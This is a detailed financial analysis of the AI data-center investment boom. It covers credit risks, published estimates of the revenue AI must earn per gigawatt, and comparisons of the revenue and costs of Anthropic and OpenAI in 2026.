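At the start of 2026, there was fairly strong reason not to worry. The hyperscalers had investment-grade credit ratings and profitable older businesses. S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, only one notch below Meta's rating. The January bulletin called the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate. AI investment was about 1 percent of US GDP, half the rise in technology investment during the 1990s boom. AI loans made up only about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's lending.

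Lenders were also charging AI-related companies little more than they charged other borrowers. The average private credit loan to such a company had an interest rate 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 6.1 points for companies in other industries. The bulletin contrasts this with high share prices and suggests that either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating future profits.

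Both groups could be right, because a lender earns the same interest whether AI succeeds modestly or hugely, while a shareholder gains from every extra dollar of profit. A company with average default risk and a small chance of enormous success could reasonably pay an ordinary interest rate and have a very high share price. The comparison is also of little use for judging the largest data center loans, because it covers companies that the data provider PitchBook classes under AI, big data or cloud technology. Their average loan was $169 million, and Hyperion borrowed about 160 times as much.

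The January judgment relied on forecasts that now look too low. They had annual spending on US data centers rising by between $100 billion and $225 billion over five years, whereas the five hyperscalers are increasing their capital spending by about $400 billion in 2026 alone. Some of that is for other purposes or other countries, but the boom has clearly grown faster than the bulletin assumed, and so has the need for outside money.

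Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that it would be premature to say data center financing poses the kind of risk to the whole financial system that past credit booms created. He thinks it is more useful to ask under what conditions it could. In his September draft, he warns that these financing arrangements can make investors' risks harder to see and more likely to cause losses at the same time.

Official warnings became more pointed during the year. In March BIS described the hyperscalers' arrangements as "shadow borrowing", because they work much like debt but mostly stay off the companies' balance sheets. It also noted that the cost of insuring hyperscalers' bonds against default had risen, especially for companies with lower credit ratings. In June it listed AI as one of four "pressure points" threatening global prosperity.

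The IMF's October financial stability report named a fall in AI-related assets as one of three prominent risks. It acknowledged that profits at the core AI companies had so far eased the pressure on valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). 耿 and 刘's *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (2026) reports that these risks need not threaten financial stability by themselves, but that weaknesses elsewhere in the financial system could make them much worse. The IMF's position is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's, although the IMF is more worried.

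S&P gave the most specific warning on October 30, when it kept Meta's AA- rating but changed the outlook from stable to negative, which means it may lower the rating within about two years. S&P said Meta was less able than its peers to earn money from its AI investments, and it was unsure when revenue from the spending would exceed the rising costs, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026).

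S&P expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, and Meta's free cash flow may stay negative through 2028. If AI brings in less revenue than expected, the company's debt could reach 1.1 times its yearly earnings in 2027, up from about 0.1 times in 2025. S&P could lower Meta's credit rating if the ratio stays above 1 and free cash flow is still negative after 2028.

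A ratio of 1.1 is low for most companies, and Meta would still have a strong rating after a one-notch cut. The warning matters more for companies that depend on Meta's credit. Beignet's bonds owe their A+ rating largely to Meta's lease and guarantee, so a downgrade of Meta would probably lower their rating too. Lenders would also have reason to charge more for the next similar project.

IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva put financing deals among AI companies at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt (EconoTimes, *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*, 2026). On November 19, during the second wave of the selloff, she said the IMF did not see a major correction but expected "perhaps a little bit more" (EconoTimes, *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell more than 5 percent the next day.

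Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, partly by making banks hold more capital against such loans and restricting how much they lend to any one sector. The rules would help banks survive a slump, but they would also make borrowing more expensive, mainly for neoclouds and independent developers.

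## How much revenue the spending requires

Lenders and shareholders will get their money back only if AI earns enough revenue. Published estimates of the revenue needed range from about $300 billion a year to $6 trillion. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different years, different amounts of capacity and different companies' revenue. Several are surprisingly close when converted to revenue per gigawatt.

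### The published estimates

In September, Goldman Sachs strategists led by Ryan Hammond estimated that the five hyperscalers would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years to break even. Users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns and the companies selling the applications to earn high margins, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). By comparison, the world will spend about $1.5 trillion on all software in 2026.

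Pringle reports that Zandi estimates AI will need nearly $780 billion in revenue in 2030 but expects it to earn $660 billion. In November, Apollo's Robert Bittencourt estimated that AI will need $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in revenue a year by the end of 2028. Eight months earlier, *The Balance Sheet Behind the AI Revolution* (Bittencourt, 2026) gave the same amount but set the date at 2030.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in September that data centers in the United States alone would need $3.7 trillion in revenue a year, or roughly 9 percent of GDP, according to Brown. He lowered the estimate to $3.55 trillion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). The consulting firm Bain has the highest estimate, $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to Udinmwen's *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (2026). A year earlier,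 Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) had put the requirement at $2 trillion a year by 2030.

| Estimate | Revenue needed a year | By when | Region | Capacity or spending | Required return | Whose revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, break-even | about $300bn | next few years | five US companies | – | none | hyperscalers |
| Goldman Sachs, strong returns | about $1tn | – | five US companies | – | "strong" | sellers of AI applications |
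| Zandi | nearly $780bn | 2030 | – | – | about 8% | AI industry |
| Apollo, March | $1.5–2tn | 2030 | – | $4–5tn in total | "acceptable" | end users |
| Apollo, November | $1.5–2tn | end of 2028 | – | about 100 GW | a margin for each company | end users |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | $3.7tn | at maturity | US | 183 GW | 10% | not divided by company |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October | $3.55tn | at maturity | US | 188 GW | 10% | not divided by company |
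| Bain, 2025 | $2tn | 2030 | world | 200 GW | ratio of spending to revenue | AI industry |
| Bain, 2026 | $6tn | 2031 | – | $1.5tn a year | – | AI industry |

The table leaves out Gartner's $8.5 trillion and Cahn's $1.5 trillion because each covers several years of revenue.

Another Goldman strategist, Snider, calculated that large technology companies would need more than $1 trillion of yearly profit to keep earning the returns their investors are used to, compared with the $450 billion that analysts expected for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He assumed that capital spending would average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. The average is now likely to be nearer $770 billion, so the same ratio of profit to spending would require more than $1.5 trillion of yearly profit. Maintaining those returns is far harder than breaking even, because these companies had been earning two or three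 times as much as they invested.

All of these figures are requirements, not forecasts, as *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* (McGeever, 2026) points out about Bain's $6 trillion. Bain thinks the uses of AI it can identify today will bring in only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. The other $4.2 trillion or more would have to come from new products, robots and other applications. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is likewise the yearly revenue the data centers would need once fully in operation, not a prediction that they will earn it in 2032.

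A forecast can also make the revenue gap look smaller than it is by counting revenue more broadly than the requirement does. The Swiss bank UBS expects AI revenue to exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030, after growing by 30 percent a year for six years. That would easily cover Apollo's requirement, but it implies that AI was already earning about $640 billion a year before that growth began. End users were paying far less than that, so UBS is presumably including sales by chipmakers and cloud companies, and therefore counting the same customer's money more than once.

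### What one gigawatt has to earn

The revenue that a data center needs from end users depends on three amounts:

$$R = \frac{O + A}{s}$$

$O$ is the yearly cost of running the data center, mostly electricity. $A$ is the yearly payment that repays investors' capital with a return. $s$ is the share of customers' spending that reaches the data center after the other companies in the chain take theirs.

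The payment $A$ works like a fixed mortgage payment. For an asset that costs $K$ and lasts $n$ years, with a required yearly return of $r$, it is

$$A = K\,\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Take the gigawatt that Van Nieuwerburgh prices at $41 billion. About $28 billion of that buys computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and investors require 10 percent, the yearly payment is

$$28 \times \frac{0.10}{1-1.10^{-5}} = 7.4 \text{ billion dollars}$$

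In the first year, $2.8 billion of this is the investors' return and $4.6 billion repays capital. By the fifth year, about nine-tenths of it repays capital.

The building and power supply cost $13 billion and last much longer. Over 20 years, the payment is

$$13 \times \frac{0.10}{1-1.10^{-20}} = 1.5 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The payments total $8.9 billion a year. Computing equipment is about two-thirds of the cost of the gigawatt but more than four-fifths of the yearly payment, because investors have to recover that money four times as fast. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) also puts computing at about two-thirds (67 percent) of the $7.6 trillion in AI capital spending it projects from 2026 to 2031.

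A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $0.7 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour. If staff, maintenance and insurance cost another $0.4 billion, that brings the total to $10 billion a year.

The customers have to pay more than that, since they rarely buy computing directly. Suppose a law firm pays for an AI application. The company that sells it keeps 20 percent and pays the rest to an AI lab, which keeps 37.5 percent of what it receives for research, staff and profit. The data center then gets

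$$0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$$

of the law firm's money. To collect $10 billion, it needs customers who spend $20 billion. If the lab sold its own application straight to the law firm, the first cut would disappear and $16 billion would be enough.

In August, Apollo (2026) found that AI companies further from the end user have higher profit margins. Margins reach 41 percent upstream, while the loss-making layer has a margin of −59 percent. A company with that margin spends $159 for every $100 of revenue, and its investors pay the difference.

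### Why Apollo and Van Nieuwerburgh nearly agree

According to Pringle, Bittencourt estimates that a gigawatt costs about $7 billion a year, including depreciation and operating expenses, and requires $20 billion in end-user revenue. The worked example of a gigawatt gives almost the same cost. Spreading $28 billion evenly over five years and $13 billion over 20 years comes to $6.25 billion a year, and running costs bring the total to about $7.4 billion.

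Neither sum includes a return for investors. Bittencourt adds one afterwards by giving the hyperscaler, the lab and the application company a margin each, which leaves only 35 percent of customers' spending to cover the cost of the gigawatt. The formula above counts the hyperscaler's return as a cost, which raises the cost to $10 billion and the share to 50 percent. Under both methods, customers must spend $20 billion per gigawatt. For 100 gigawatts, that comes to $2 trillion, the top of Bittencourt's range. The bottom of his range, $1.5 trillion, works out to $15 billion per gigawatt.

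Dividing Van Nieuwerburgh's totals by capacity gives

$$\frac{3{,}725}{183} = 20.4 \qquad\qquad \frac{3{,}550}{188} = 18.9$$

billion dollars per gigawatt for September and October. He assumes that half of revenue is left after operating costs to repay investors, and that computing equipment lasts six years. On a $41 billion gigawatt, the payment would then be about $8 billion a year and the required revenue $16 billion, which is $3 billion short of his October figure.

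Rising construction costs explain most of the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt is for 2025, and he expects the cost to rise by about 4 percent a year, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. The October version of his estimate has nearly $9 trillion of investment for 188 gigawatts, or just under $48 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the yearly payment per gigawatt is about $9.3 billion and the required revenue is $18.6 billion.

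Apollo and Van Nieuwerburgh therefore agree on how much revenue a gigawatt must earn. Their totals differ because Apollo counts about 100 gigawatts at the end of 2028, while Van Nieuwerburgh counts nearly twice as many in 2032. Their agreement is only modest support for the $20 billion figure, because both estimates depend heavily on a round assumption about the share of revenue available to pay for the data center. Neither of the assumed shares, 35 and 50 percent, was measured in a mature AI industry.

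Between his September and October versions, investment fell from $10.3 trillion to nearly $9 trillion even though the capacity in operation rose. He doesn't explain the change in either version, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). One likely reason is that the September total included money spent before 2033 on another 118 gigawatts that would open later, while the October scenario leaves out later proposals.

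### What Goldman's break-even figure leaves out

Goldman's $300 billion figure is less than a tenth of Van Nieuwerburgh's requirement, but it covers only five companies over the next few years, counts the money that reaches them rather than what end users pay, and includes no return beyond recovering the cost.

In the one-gigawatt example, annual depreciation is $6.25 billion on $41 billion of assets, or about 15 percent. At that rate, $300 billion would cover a year's depreciation on about $2 trillion of assets, with little left for electricity and nothing for shareholders. The five companies will have spent close to that $2 trillion on AI from 2025 through 2027.

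The break-even point will also rise. Goldman expects the five companies' capital spending to grow by 54 percent in 2027 and 12 percent in 2028, reaching $1.4 trillion. Yearly depreciation on their AI assets would be roughly $500 billion once the equipment bought in 2028 was in use. Goldman's strategists say AI revenue is still below the break-even level, although sales are growing quickly.

The gap between Goldman's two figures, $300 billion and $1 trillion, is about what the formula would predict. Raising the return from zero to 10 percent increases the yearly payment on a gigawatt by 43 percent, from $6.25 billion to $8.9 billion. The same increase would take $300 billion to about $430 billion. If users spent $1 trillion on applications, the companies selling them would spend 43 percent of that revenue on computing and keep the rest for other costs and profit.

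### What Zandi counts differently

Zandi estimates that AI will need $780 billion in revenue in 2030, less than half of what Apollo thinks it will need in 2028. His estimate is lower because he thinks less capital will need a return. He is no more optimistic about revenue, which he forecasts will grow 35 percent a year, far below the growth that Apollo's requirement calls for.

His own numbers give a rough idea of that capital. The gap in 2030 is $120 billion before tax, or about $95 billion after tax at the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent. The return he expects is about 4 percentage points below what investors require:

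$$\frac{95}{0.04} \approx 2{,}400 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Lenders supply about a third of the capital, so his forecast of more than $1 trillion of debt in 2030 implies a somewhat larger total of about $3 trillion. By comparison, 100 gigawatts would cost $4.1 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's price, and his October scenario includes nearly $9 trillion of investment through 2032.

In Zandi's estimate, each dollar of capital must bring in 26 to 33 cents of revenue a year. In the one-gigawatt example, it must bring in 24 cents if the data center keeps everything customers pay and 49 cents if it keeps half. Zandi may therefore allow less for other companies' margins than Apollo does, but his smaller capital base explains more of the difference between their estimates. He may assume a slower buildout, or he may count only what the equipment will still be worth in 2030 after depreciation, which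 would be much less than the companies paid for it.

The capital base also helps explain Zandi's estimate of an after-tax shortfall equal to 12 percent of all the capital invested in AI. The return falls short by only about 4 percentage points a year, so the 12 percent must cover more than one year. It looks like the combined value of several years of shortfalls, since Zandi expects the gap to last until the mid-2030s. On capital of $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion, 12 percent is about $290 billion to $360 billion, or three to four years of the 2030 gap.

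Zandi concludes that AI share prices could fall meaningfully, depending on how much of the shortfall investors have already priced in. Under his forecast, the data centers would still earn enough to cover their running costs and replace worn-out chips. The loss he describes would be much smaller than the roughly $8.6 trillion that US shares lost between October and November 20.

### Why Bain's estimate tripled

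Bain & Company works from a ratio instead of building up the cost of a data center. It looked at how much cloud companies can sustainably spend on capital for each dollar of revenue, and found that $500 billion of yearly capital spending corresponds to $2 trillion of yearly revenue, or four times the spending. At the same ratio, spending $1.5 trillion a year would require $6 trillion of yearly revenue, which matches Bain's new figure.

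Bain's revenue requirement therefore seems to have tripled because expected spending tripled, not because AI became a worse investment. Other forecasts of capital spending rose nearly as fast. According to *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026), analysts in September 2025 expected the five hyperscalers to spend $495 billion in 2027, and a year later they expected $1,131 billion.

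A ratio is quick to apply, but it treats spending on growth as permanent. A company that doubles its capacity this year spends far more than it will later need to replace worn-out equipment. If spending stayed at $1.5 trillion a year and all of it went to replacement, it would maintain 240 gigawatts, at $6.25 billion a year per gigawatt. That capacity would need $4.8 trillion of revenue, at $20 billion per gigawatt. Bain's $6 trillion is 25% higher.

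Bain's earlier estimate, from 2025, was probably too low for the capacity it was meant to support. Its $2 trillion in revenue for 200 gigawatts comes to $10 billion per gigawatt, half of Apollo's figure. Spending $500 billion a year for five years would pay for 200 gigawatts only if each gigawatt cost $12.5 billion, which is about the price of the building and power supply without any chips.

Most of the remaining difference between Bain's $6 trillion and Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion arises because Bain's figure is for the world and Van Nieuwerburgh's is for the United States. Goldman Sachs (2026) estimates that companies will invest $1 trillion in AI worldwide this year, including $581 billion in the United States. If the American share stayed at 58 percent, Van Nieuwerburgh's requirement would imply about $6.1 trillion worldwide. *The Growing Compute Shortage* (Bittencourt, 2026) also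 supports a total in this range. Forecasts put worldwide data-center demand at 200 to 300 gigawatts by 2030, which would mean $4 trillion to $6 trillion at Bittencourt's rate per gigawatt, though not all of that demand is for AI.

### Which assumption matters most

The worked gigawatt needs $20 billion a year from customers. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

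| Assumption changed | Revenue needed per gigawatt ($bn) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | – |
| One-third of customers' spending reaches the data center, not half | 30.0 | +50% |
| 70% of customers' spending reaches the data center | 14.3 | −29% |
| Chips last 3 years, not 5 | 27.8 | +39% |
| Chips last 8 years | 15.8 | −21% |
| A gigawatt costs $50 billion, not $41 billion | 23.9 | +20% |
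| Investors require 15%, not 10% | 23.1 | +15% |
| Investors require 5% | 17.2 | −14% |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 21.4 | +7% |

The share of the price that reaches the data center has the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. It depends on how much the labs and application companies can keep, and on how much they spend on research. If the labs became very profitable while customer prices stayed the same, less money would be left for the data center owners.

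Chip life has almost as large an effect on the required revenue. Shortening it from five years to three adds $7.8 billion, while extending it to eight saves only $4.2 billion. The owner of a three-year chip has to recover the same purchase price from far fewer payments.

Van Nieuwerburgh's tests give similar results. If the share of revenue left after operating costs falls from a half to a third, the revenue he estimates is needed rises from $3.55 trillion to $5.38 trillion. If computing equipment lasts three years instead of six, it rises to $5.7 trillion, according to EconoTimes. The mortgage formula also gives $5.7 trillion when applied to his split of costs, so he is probably using a very similar calculation. Chip life has the larger effect in his tests only because he halves it, while he cuts the share of revenue left after operating costs by a third. The calculation assumes a chip life,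 and evidence is needed to establish how long chips actually earn revenue.

The return investors require affects the revenue needed less than the debate over it might suggest. Raising it from 5 to 15 percent increases the required revenue by only a third, because chips wear out so quickly that most of each payment goes to recovering their cost. For a building that lasts 20 years, the same change would double the payment. Accepting a lower return on chips would therefore do little to close the revenue gap.

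Huang gave the $50 billion price in the table in October, and a McKinsey projection that Apollo (2026) cited in July also uses it. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft implies a similar price. He assumed that AI equipment costs $40 million per megawatt but fills only 70 percent of a campus. If it filled the whole campus, the equipment would cost $40 billion per gigawatt, and the total would be $53 billion.

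The table also assumes that a chip earns the same amount every year, but newer chips usually make older ones less valuable. If income from the equipment fell by 20 percent a year, the owner would need $10.5 billion from it in the first year and $4.3 billion in the fifth, instead of $7.4 billion every year. Customers would have to spend about $26 billion in the first year to support the gigawatt. An owner who had a slow start would struggle to make up the shortfall later, because the equipment would earn less each year.

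Delays are expensive for a similar reason. If a finished gigawatt of capacity sits idle for a year without power, investors have to recover $45.1 billion instead of $41 billion, even if the chips don't age, which raises the required revenue by 9 percent to $21.8 billion.

Changing several assumptions at once widens the range. With a three-year chip life and a one-third share, the gigawatt needs almost $42 billion a year in revenue. With a six-year chip life, an 8 percent return and a 70 percent share, it needs $12 billion. Reasonable estimates for the same data center can therefore differ by a factor of about three and a half. The rest of the twentyfold spread in published estimates comes from differences in the capacity included, the assumed opening dates and whose revenue is counted.

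### How much capacity, and how soon

The amount of capacity is also uncertain. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, expects American data centers to need about 118 gigawatts in 2030 and 207 gigawatts in 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). These totals appear to include existing data centers. The United States had about 50 gigawatts when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft, so BloombergNEF's forecast implies additions of roughly 157 gigawatts by 2033, compared with his 188 gigawatts by 2032. At his October rate, 157 gigawatts would need about $3 trillion a year in revenue.

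Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) concludes that over half of the announced capacity is unlikely to be built by 2035 because of waits for grid connections, equipment and permits. Van Nieuwerburgh's total already assumes many cancellations, so halving it to reflect Rystad's estimate would be a mistake.

If companies build less, they spend less and need less revenue, but that does not by itself make any data center more profitable. Scarcity could help by keeping prices high, but Van Nieuwerburgh warns that today's shortage does not show what prices will be once the sites now under construction open.

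Timing has a much larger effect on whether the industry can meet the requirement. According to Pringle, Bittencourt calculates that AI revenue would have to multiply by 2.3 to 2.6 every year for two years to reach $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion by the end of 2028. That is a total increase by a factor of 5.3 to 6.8, which implies that AI revenue is now a little under $300 billion a year.

If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2028. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that would support 58 of the 100 gigawatts. If revenue grew 35 percent a year, as Zandi expects, it would reach about $530 billion, enough for 26 gigawatts. Zandi's gap of $120 billion looks small partly because he expects companies to need a return on much less capital. If companies built as much as Apollo expects and revenue grew as Zandi expects, the gap would be around $1 trillion or more.

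Revenue would have to grow only 52 to 61 percent a year from today's level to reach the same amount by the end of 2030, the year Bittencourt used in March. He thought then that $4 trillion to $5 trillion of investment would make that revenue necessary by 2030. A hundred gigawatts of capacity at $41 billion to $50 billion each costs about the same, so the investment behind his estimate has hardly changed. The companies are installing the capacity sooner, which gives customers two fewer years to start paying for it.

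Bittencourt compares $2 trillion with the combined size of the world's markets for business software and online advertising. To earn that much a year by 2028, AI companies would have to build the equivalent of both markets in about two years. The target looks easier when compared with the $60 trillion that he says employers worldwide pay for knowledge work, of which it is about 3 percent.

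## How much AI earns now, and from whom

Apollo's growth calculation implicitly starts from AI revenue of about $290 billion a year, a total that no company reports. The easiest part to check is the combined revenue of the two largest AI labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, which was $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That pace is equivalent to $108 billion a year, or 37 percent of the $290 billion.

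### What the two labs earn

Anthropic published its accounts in an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It filed the first public version on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. OpenAI is still private, so its numbers come from documents it gave investors, as reported by The Wall Street Journal and other outlets.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
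|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6bn | $13.1bn |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | about $10bn |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | $2.5bn | −$10.9bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Annualized revenue in October | $81bn | about $50bn |

In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was almost three times Anthropic's. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 41 percent lower than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI's sales had nearly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Most figures in the Anthropic column come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. OpenAI's third-quarter results come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and its 2025 revenue comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

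Anthropic's revenue growth slowed over the summer, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the slowdown wasn't only the usual fall in percentage growth as a company gets larger. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million, which explains less than half of the $1.4 billion decline.

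OpenAI's growth, by contrast, picked up after a slower period as customers bought more of its recent models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its business with companies doubled in the quarter and now accounts for more than half of revenue. If that share already applied to the third quarter, companies contributed at least $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase.

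### Recognized revenue and run rate

A company recognizes revenue under accounting rules as it delivers the service. Run-rate revenue is an estimate of a year's sales at the current pace. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains how Anthropic calculates it:

$$\text{run rate} = 13 \times \text{usage fees, last 28 days} + 12 \times \text{monthly subscription fees}$$

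Usage fees, which customers pay according to how much work a model does, made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Multiplying 28 days of these fees by 13 gives roughly a year's worth (364 days), so an unusually busy month has a large effect on the run rate. If usage in October was 10 percent above normal, Anthropic collected about $500 million more than usual, but its run rate rose by more than $6 billion.

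Anthropic's run rate and recognized revenue agree closely when they cover the same months. Sacra estimates a run rate of $65 billion in July, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September. The midpoint is $68 billion, and third-quarter recognized revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion. Most of the gap between $67.8 billion and the $81 billion run rate comes from October, when the run rate rose by about 14 percent. If sales stayed flat after October, Anthropic would recognize about $20 billion in the fourth quarter, 19 percent more than in the third. Anthropic warned in the filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

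OpenAI's run rate deserves more caution. In October the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A real fall that large is hard to reconcile with a quarter of almost 50 percent growth, so the two figures probably measured different things. Third-quarter revenue times four is $40 billion, and a rise to $50 billion a month later would be fast but believable.

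### What the revenue costs

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. That spending covers research as well as serving customers. The increase helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

About half of that computing bill, $5.0 billion, went on short-term rented capacity, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An 11 percent lower price for this capacity would have eliminated the operating loss. The loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. It is therefore a fairly weak sign of trouble. The rising cost of computing matters more,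 because it shows that Anthropic had to pay a premium to meet customer demand.

Anthropic's net losses look far worse, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but almost all of this comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the shares it has promised to noteholders become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as an expense, even though no cash leaves the company. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Both entries reflect a higher share valuation and don't show what customers pay.

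Cash flow is a better guide. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, but used $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

OpenAI is a long way from that position. Its operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion, including $2.6 billion of share-based pay that its adjusted figure leaves out. Before share-based pay, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter, but the loss still grew by $800 million because revenue was higher.

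Part of the difference probably comes from who uses the products. More than a billion people used ChatGPT each week in August, and many of them pay nothing. OpenAI began showing them ads in February, and by August the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, or about a dollar per weekly user. Two labs with broadly similar technology can therefore have very different finances, and neither is a reliable guide to the whole industry.

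### One payment of $100

Adding lab revenue to the revenue of cloud companies and chipmakers counts some of the same money more than once. Suppose an insurer pays $100 for software that reads claims, and the software company keeps $20 and pays an AI lab $80 for the model behind it. If the lab spends 58 cents of each dollar on computing, as Anthropic did, about $46.50 goes to a cloud company. At AWS's operating margin of 39 percent, the cloud company keeps $18 as profit and has $28.50 of costs. Chips and other computing equipment make up about three-quarters of a data center's yearly cost, so their makers get roughly $21.40.

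| Company | Revenue it reports | Amount not passed down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | $100.00 | $20.00 |
| AI lab | $80.00 | $33.50 |
| Cloud company | $46.50 | $25.10 |
| Equipment makers | $21.40 | $21.40 |
| Total | $247.90 | $100.00 |

Together, the four companies report almost $250 of AI revenue from one $100 payment. The split is illustrative, because large customers such as Anthropic probably negotiate prices below AWS's average. The equipment makers received their share years earlier, when the cloud company bought the chips.

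Comparisons of AI labs' revenue are also less exact than they look, because accounting rules allow two ways of recording sales made through a cloud company's marketplace. When a customer buys Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the cloud company keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue, while a lab that counted only its own share would report $80.

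Investors' money can let an AI company pay its suppliers more than it collects from customers. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of that went to Microsoft. On those numbers, Microsoft received around $125 for every $100 that customers paid OpenAI. Measuring AI demand by Microsoft's receipts from OpenAI would therefore have overstated what OpenAI's customers were willing to pay.

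### What the cloud companies add

AWS revenue rose 39 percent to $45.98 billion in the third quarter. Google Cloud's rose 103 percent to about $31 billion. Oracle's cloud revenue grew 62 percent in its quarter to August, and Microsoft's cloud growth also accelerated. These figures combine AI revenue with revenue from ordinary storage, databases and office software.

The increase over a year is more informative than the total. AWS and Google Cloud together sold about $28.5 billion more than in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's whole computing bill was $9.9 billion. Even if all of that went to those two companies, and Anthropic had paid them nothing a year earlier, it would account for only about a third of their growth, excluding their commissions on Claude sales. The true share is lower because Anthropic has other suppliers. Other customers must have provided most of the growth, although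 some of them are also AI labs that spend investors' money.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic accounts for at most about 21 percent of AWS's sales or 32 percent of Google Cloud's, and it can't reach both limits at once. Amazon doesn't disclose Anthropic's actual share. Either limit would be a large share for one customer, but both businesses would still be growing quickly without Anthropic.

### Whether the $290 billion base holds up

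The two labs' October run rates add up to $131 billion. If end users do pay $290 billion a year, about $160 billion of that is still unaccounted for.

Software companies that resell the labs' models add relatively little revenue. Even if half of the labs' revenue came through these companies, and each kept 20 percent of what its customers paid, end users would pay only about $16 billion more than the labs report in revenue.

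The cloud companies can fill more of the gap. AWS and Google Cloud together bring in about $114 billion a year more than they did a year ago. Subtracting Anthropic's spending on computing, which is at most $39 billion a year, leaves at least $75 billion. Adding that to the labs' revenue and the resellers' share gives about $220 billion. Some of the $75 billion should not count, because it is ordinary cloud growth or payments from other labs. But the total also leaves out the AI services that cloud companies were already selling a year ago, Microsoft's Copilot, Chinese companies and many smaller sellers.

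Apollo also starts from the end of 2026 rather than October. If both labs kept growing at their third-quarter pace, their combined run rate would be about $170 billion by then. December 4 reports of weak revenue at OpenAI make that pace doubtful.

The $290 billion figure is therefore possible, but it requires a broad definition of AI revenue and a strong end to the year. Zandi's forecast of $660 billion in 2030, after four years of 35 percent growth, implies only about $200 billion in 2026. The two figures differ partly because a growing business earns less over the full year than its annualized revenue at year-end.

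| Starting revenue | Basis | Yearly growth needed to reach $1.5–2 trillion in two years |
|---|---|---|
| $108bn | two labs, third quarter times four | 3.7 to 4.3 times |
| $131bn | two labs, October run rate | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| $200bn | implied by Zandi's forecast for 2026 | 2.7 to 3.2 times |
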